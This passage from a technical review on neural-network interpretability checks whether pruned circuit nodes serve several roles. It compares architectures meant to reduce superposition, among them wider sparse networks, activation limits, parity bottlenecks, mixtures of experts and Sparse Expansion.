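One can test whether a change in a node's activity reflects reuse by restoring its pruned inputs one at a time until the activity matches the full model again. The node has a second role if an input that matters for this match carries an unrelated feature and later units use that feature, but not if the input only cancels another or adds a constant.

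Ablating nodes in the full model and testing it on different tasks can also reveal other roles. Sheng and Fu did this with nodes that appeared in the circuit for a proof combining several rules, but not in the circuits for the individual rules. In the sparse model, removing these nodes reduced accuracy on the combined proofs but largely preserved it on the individual rules. This is evidence that the nodes have a specific role in combining rules, though they could have other roles in tasks that Sheng and Fu didn't test. Gao and colleagues released their circuits, so it would be easy to check which nodes appear in the circuits for several of the 20 tasks. Some overlap is likely even if each node has only one role, because two tasks about brackets may need the same bracket detector.

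### A checklist for one node

The comparison should use the same prompts in both models and the full model's normalisation scales, without a fitted scale. It should also cover several pruning runs, since a node that appears in only one may have been kept by chance.

| What to compare | Expected if the circuit is faithful | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The node's activity at every token of the task's prompts | The values closely match | The sign changes, or the two sets of values are unrelated |
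| The change in activity when a relevant detail changes, such as the first name | The same change in both models | Only the pruned model's node responds |
| The attention pattern, if the node belongs to a head | The same tokens get most of the attention | The pattern is flat only in the pruned model |
| The effect of ablating this node alone | The same predictions get worse | The full model's predictions hardly change, and no other node provides a backup |
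| Behaviour on prompts unlike those used for pruning, such as same-gender names | Both models succeed and fail on the same prompts | The pruned model follows a different rule |
| The node's activity and effects in the full model on other text, compared with its role in the circuit | The same role, or no activity | Unrelated inputs activate it and later units use the result, which indicates reuse even if the node passes every other check |

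## Design choices that leave less room for reuse

Checking every unit for a second role takes a lot of work, so it would help to start with a network whose design makes sharing units less likely. Researchers have tried giving networks more units, limiting how many can be active at once, and using different weights for different inputs.

### More units for the same number of weights

In a network of fixed size, lowering L0 makes circuits smaller but worsens the loss. Gao and colleagues found that widening the network at the same L0 improved both circuit size and loss. A wider network has more places to put each weight and fewer weights per unit. Doubling every width at the same L0 halves the average number of connections per unit. A neuron with six inputs and six outputs would be left with three of each, reducing the number of paths through it from 36 to nine.

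The smaller circuits are weak evidence of less sharing, because counting edges favours networks whose units have few connections. Gao and colleagues' binarisation test is slightly better evidence. At the same L0, circuits in larger networks were generally easier to reduce to two values per node, as one would expect if each node represented less, but this trend was very noisy.

Gao and colleagues suggest widths in the millions, which would be hard to reach with the current recipe. With 1 million residual channels and 4 million neurons per layer, each MLP weight matrix would have 4 trillion entries, and the recipe computes gradients for all of them, including the zeros. In an eight-layer model, the minimum of four nonzero weights per neuron would alone require 128 million nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues have not yet managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero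 weights.

A little superposition might persist at any width if, as they also suggest, it is useful to the network in its own right. Measuring the share of reused units at several widths and the same L0 would test this. As width grows, the share should keep falling towards zero if the network reuses units because it has too few, but level off if reuse is useful in itself.

Even at present widths, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. GPUs are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On an H100 chip, the hardware for dense blocks performs about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the hardware that handles everything else. Training for longer doesn't solve the problem either, because it lowered the loss but generally made the models' circuits larger.

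### Splitting the neurons of a trained network

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of adding neurons to much smaller networks without adding weights. Their method, *fixed parameter expansion*, starts from a dense network that has nearly finished training. It replaces each neuron with α copies, assigns each of the neuron's input weights to exactly one copy, and gives every copy the original output weights. It then deletes the smallest weights until the network has as many weights as it started with, and training continues.

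One task was to decide whether a logical formula is true. The formula has eight clauses of four variables each, and it is true if all four variables in at least one clause are true. Each clause therefore acts as a feature.

| Network | Neurons | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 8 | 78.7% |
| Expanded, inputs divided at random | 16 | 88.7% |
| Expanded, each clause kept together | 16 | 99.4% |

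Random division helps because it separates clauses more often than it breaks them up. Suppose each clause has k variables. The chance that all k go to the same copy is α × α^(−k), or 1 in 8 when k is 4 and α is 2. Two clauses still collide in full only if all 2k of their variables go to the same copy, which has a chance of

α × α^(−2k) = α^(−(2k−1)),

or 1 in 128. A network with many neurons will almost certainly keep each clause whole somewhere, while losing nearly all the collisions. With only eight neurons, a given clause has roughly a 60% chance of staying whole in at least one copy, which probably explains much of the gap between the two expanded networks.

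Expansion also improved image classification, most of all in the narrowest networks. The gains were sometimes large, but a 32-neuron classifier split four ways only matched a dense one with about 1.2 times as many nonzero weights. In image classification, grouping related inputs worked no better than dividing them at random. Accuracy was generally lower when Kong and colleagues gave the copies overlapping inputs, so separating the inputs matters as well as adding neurons.

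They also report that the neurons' weights became less similar to each other. Some of that is automatic, since two neurons that each receive a random quarter of the inputs have few inputs in common. They did not test the method on transformers, where it would not separate two unrelated features carried by one residual channel. Both features would go to the same copy, however the method divides the inputs.

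### Limiting how many neurons are active

Weight sparsity seems to work best with moderate activation sparsity. Gao and colleagues varied the number of active units while keeping L0 and total size fixed. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but too much made it worse. They also found that sparse weights allow more units to be active before the features become polysemantic, so the two kinds of sparsity can partly replace each other.

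Korznikov and colleagues relied on activation sparsity alone. Their sparse model is one of 35 they trained, using seven widths and limits of 8, 16, 32 or 64 active neurons per layer, or no limit. They scored four of these models on their test of neuron descriptions, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Interpretability score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
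| 256 | None | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| 1,024 | None | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| 8,192 | None | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

Giving the dense models 32 times as many neurons raised the score by only 0.10. Limiting their weights at the same width raised it by another 0.20. Extra neurons alone therefore don't make a network use them cleanly, at least when its weights are unlimited.

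The limit costs some performance. The sparse model has the same loss as the dense model with 1,024 neurons per layer, so it needs eight times as many neurons to do equally well. Across all 35 models, the loss approximately followed

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015),

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by the 256 residual channels, and K is the number allowed to be active. By this formula, going from 64 active neurons to 8 requires only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that very sparse language models could remain competitive. But their widest model with eight active neurons had 22.9% dead neurons, compared with 3.5% at half the width, so further widening may bring less than the formula predicts.

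A limit on active neurons reduces reuse by preventing the network from spreading a feature over hundreds of neurons, but it also makes context-dependent reuse safer. If only eight of 8,192 neurons are active at a token, two roles of the same neuron will rarely be needed at once. The high score suggests that this model has little context-dependent reuse, though the test gives little weight to roles with weak activity.

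The limit also does not constrain the residual stream. Each layer has 32 neurons for every residual channel, and their output weights are dense, so the neurons have to share channels. A network can therefore have very clean neurons and still have a lot of superposition between its layers.

### Where features go when a layer shrinks

When Korznikov and colleagues compressed their layer of 8,192 neurons into 1,024, each new neuron mixed roughly 150 original neurons. About 20 new neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with each original.

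A layer could fit 8,192 features into 1,024 neurons by assigning each feature to one neuron, shared with seven features from other contexts, or by spreading every feature over many neurons, so that each neuron carries a mixture. The results are much closer to the second arrangement. The weights also support this. For each new neuron, the researchers averaged the weights of the original neurons in proportion to how much each contributed. The cosine similarity between this average and the new neuron's actual weights was typically 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the original neurons.

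The figure of 20, like the figure of 150, is probably too high because several originals are active at once. The same problem affects the finding that originals often active together share more of the new neurons. If two originals are always active together, this measurement makes their new neurons look identical even if each has its own. Sharing neurons this way would be a poor way to compress, since features that occur together interfere the most.

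The new layer's error was 7.8% of the variance in the original layer's output, so it may also have dropped some rare features altogether.

For weight-sparse networks, the main limitation is that the new layer could use any number of weights, so it could spread a feature over 20 neurons without penalty. If weights were restricted, giving each feature one neuron and sharing that neuron across contexts would use fewer of them, and the sharing would be harder to detect. A good next experiment would be to compress the same layer into a weight-sparse one. The original neurons would provide a list of roles to look for, which no one has for Gao and colleagues' models.

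### Limiting what a block reads

*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, 2026) limits the input of each MLP block instead. Before the block reads the residual stream, the model replaces the stream's activity with a combination of a few directions from a fixed list, which is much longer than the number of channels. The list begins with the channels, and a simple formula generates every other direction as a pattern of plus and minus signs. Any two generated directions have a dot product of at most 2/√d + 1/d, where d is the number of channels. For 2,048 channels that is about 0.045, compared with 0.5 in the example of three features in two dimensions.

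This design allows for more features than channels and makes the sharing of channels explicit. The MLP block can use only the directions that the model selects. Mack and colleagues estimate that at 1.3 billion parameters, training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute as for a dense model of similar ability, far less than weight sparsity requires.

Mack and colleagues' model selects directions by absolute value, so a direction can have a positive or a negative strength. The two signs usually had unrelated meanings, so Mack and colleagues count them as two features. This finding makes it more likely that positive and negative values of a residual channel also have unrelated roles in Gao and colleagues' models, which keep the largest values regardless of sign.

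### Keeping only the strongest neurons of a dense model

An option that takes less compute is to ignore most of an ordinary model's activity. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept about 50 of the strongest neuron activations per token in existing language models and set the rest to zero. They treated positive and negative activity as separate features, then compared these sparsified layers with transcoders.

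The sparsified layers did badly without correction. After the researchers trained one linear map to correct the output, the model's predictions were closer to the original model's than with a transcoder, although the transcoder reproduced the layer's output more accurately. Some of what a transcoder reproduces therefore seems to make little difference to predictions.

Many transcoder features also had weights that closely matched those of a single neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features accounted for 58% of feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. They tended to reappear when the researchers retrained a transcoder from a different random start, while the other features varied more. This gives some reason to trust neurons over learned features. Korznikov and colleagues reached a compatible result in their sparse model, where the true neurons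 are known. A transcoder recovered the neurons' output weights with an average cosine similarity of only 0.71.

However, the neurons have one clear role only near the top of their activation range. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how easy it is to tell a unit's examples from those of other units. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on their strongest examples but noticeably worse on examples from the whole range, and a neuron's weaker activity formed several coherent clusters. In one layer they examined closely, a transcoder feature that matched a neuron was active only about a third as often as the neuron. The feature may capture only the neuron's main role.

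For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the transcoder feature that best detected each one and looked at the text that activated it most strongly. That text contained the phrase 76% of the time. For neurons the figure was close to zero, even though the neurons separated text with and without the phrase almost perfectly. The phrases probably activate these neurons weakly, while the neurons' strongest activity means something else. As with softmax linear units, looking only at strong activity would hide these roles. Removing the weak activity gives a simpler replacement for the model, but the original model still uses any roles that activity has.

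In Gemma 4, which divides its MLP neurons into many separate groups, neurons matched 20% of the phrases.

### Separate neurons for separate contexts

A *mixture of experts* replaces the single MLP block in each layer with many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. If one feature occurs in code and another in recipes, the network can put them in different experts, which reduces the need for them to share a neuron. The router also provides the context signal that reuse would otherwise require, once for a whole expert.

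Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this on toy networks that compress a list of features and reconstruct it. With 20 features and six dimensions, a dense network represented about ten features, and any two of them could interfere. A network with three experts of two dimensions each represented about eight, and features in different experts could not interfere. In larger toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions in total, the dense network had the most features per dimension, and networks with more experts had fewer. The dense network also had the lowest loss, though the gap shrank as the number of experts grew.

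Part of that trend may come from the measure. It averages over experts using weights that already add up to 1, then divides by the number of experts active at once, which was 1, 2 and 5 in the three networks. Taken literally, this formula would lower the figure for networks with more active experts even if each expert were equally crowded. The comparison between the dense network and the one with a single active expert doesn't have this problem.

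Experts still contain superposition. When all features were equally important, every feature in the experts was in superposition. In another experiment, 461 of 1,000 experts had no feature with its own dimension. Chaudhari and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to real transformers.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, studied 12 real language models. For each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of LaTeX, they trained simple classifiers to detect the concept from as few as one neuron and as many as 64. A single neuron was often nearly enough in models with experts, but often did poorly in dense models. A model with experts and 1 billion active parameters did better than a related dense model with 7 billion, and models that use a smaller share of their experts per token tended to do better still.

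The comparison favours experts in at least two ways. The researchers report the best neurons in the whole model, and a model with many experts has more neurons to choose from. They also test each expert only on the tokens that the router sends to it. This is reasonable because the expert's neurons are idle on all other tokens, but the router may already have done most of the sorting. If 90% of the tokens sent to an expert contain the concept, a classifier that labels every token positive gets an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.95.

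A neuron that detects one concept well can also have a second role that none of the 58 concepts covers. Herbst and colleagues describe experts as specialists in narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) cites evidence that an expert can take part in several domains, and therefore studies specialisation neuron by neuron. A test for reuse would have to cover everything the router sends to an expert.

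Gao and colleagues hope to combine experts with sparse weights. They expect that a network which doesn't use every parameter on every input could have more nonzero weights without returning to superposition. This makes sense because sparse weights limit how many connections a neuron has, while experts limit how many kinds of text use those connections. But all experts would still share the residual stream, so features from different experts could use the same channel.

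### Separate weights for the same neuron

Experts are separate neurons, so it is hard to tell how a single neuron would have behaved in their place. Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, developed *Sparse Expansion*, which gives the same neuron different weights depending on the input. It starts from a trained dense model and divides each layer's inputs into clusters, usually 16. For each cluster, it copies the layer's weights and deletes most of them, choosing which to keep so that the output on that cluster changes as little as possible. When the model runs, each input uses the copy for its cluster.

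If a neuron depends on the same few inputs everywhere, one set of sparse weights should do almost as well as 16. But if the neuron is reused, depending on some inputs inside strings and different ones inside function definitions, separate sets should work much better, because a single set has to cover both.

To predict which neurons would benefit, the researchers measured how far each neuron's output distribution is from a bell curve with the same mean and spread. They call neurons with a large distance *entangled*. In Llama-2-7B with 90% of the weights removed, one entangled neuron had 1.77 times as much error with a single set of weights as with separate sets. For a randomly chosen neuron with a nearly bell-shaped output, the ratio was 1.18. In one layer of Pythia-1.4B, 98% of the most entangled neurons had outputs closer to a bell curve within clusters than across all text, with a median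 reduction in distance of 42%.

These results show that some neurons need different weights for different inputs when weights are scarce, but not that those neurons have several roles. A neuron with one role could have an output near 5 inside quotation marks and near 0 everywhere else. Its distribution would have two peaks and be far from a bell curve. Clustering that separates quoted text from other text would leave one peak in each cluster and make the neuron easier to approximate. Sawmya and colleagues also estimated how many bell curves each neuron's distribution contains, and found almost no relation between this number and how much the neuron benefited.

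Comparing the weights that survive in each copy could provide better evidence. A neuron that keeps the same inputs in every cluster probably has one role, while one that keeps unrelated inputs is a candidate for reuse. However, the method separates only the input side. All the copies are meant to reproduce the same output, so only ablation could show whether the neuron has different effects in different clusters. Comparing the weights would be a small experiment in a weight-sparse model, since a neuron with nine input weights has only nine that could differ between clusters.

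### Comparing the choices

The costs and benefits come from different kinds of network, so they can't be used to rank the choices. For someone who wants to rule out reuse, the last column matters most. Combining weight sparsity with experts looks most promising, because experts restrict the contexts in which each neuron is used and sparse weights shorten the remaining checks. No one appears to have published tests for reuse in such a model.

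| Choice | Cost | Measured benefit | Where superposition could remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More width at the same L0 | Weight-sparse models need 100–1,000 times the compute of dense ones | Lower loss and smaller circuits together | Shared residual channels, and units with several paths through them |
| Fixed parameter expansion | More neurons, but no additional nonzero weights | Accuracy on a logic task rises from 78.7% to 88.7% with random splits and 99.4% with ideal ones | Features that arrive through the same input |
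| Few active neurons | Eight times as many neurons for the same loss | Interpretability score of 0.866, against 0.605 at the same loss | The dense residual stream, attention, and different roles at different tokens |
| Sparse reads by MLP blocks | 8–14 times the training cost of a dense model | Features detect concepts at least as well as those of sparse autoencoders | Positive and negative values of one direction, and attention |
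| Keeping only the strongest neurons of a dense model | Training one linear map per layer | Predictions closer to the original model's than with transcoders | The weak activity that the replacement leaves out |
| Mixture of experts | More parameters to store, and slightly higher loss in toy networks | Single neurons detect more concepts | Within each expert, and in the residual stream they share |
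| Sparse Expansion | 16 sparse copies of each layer's weights | A single set of weights has 1.77 times the error for an entangled neuron, 1.18 times for a random one | The neuron's output, which all copies share |
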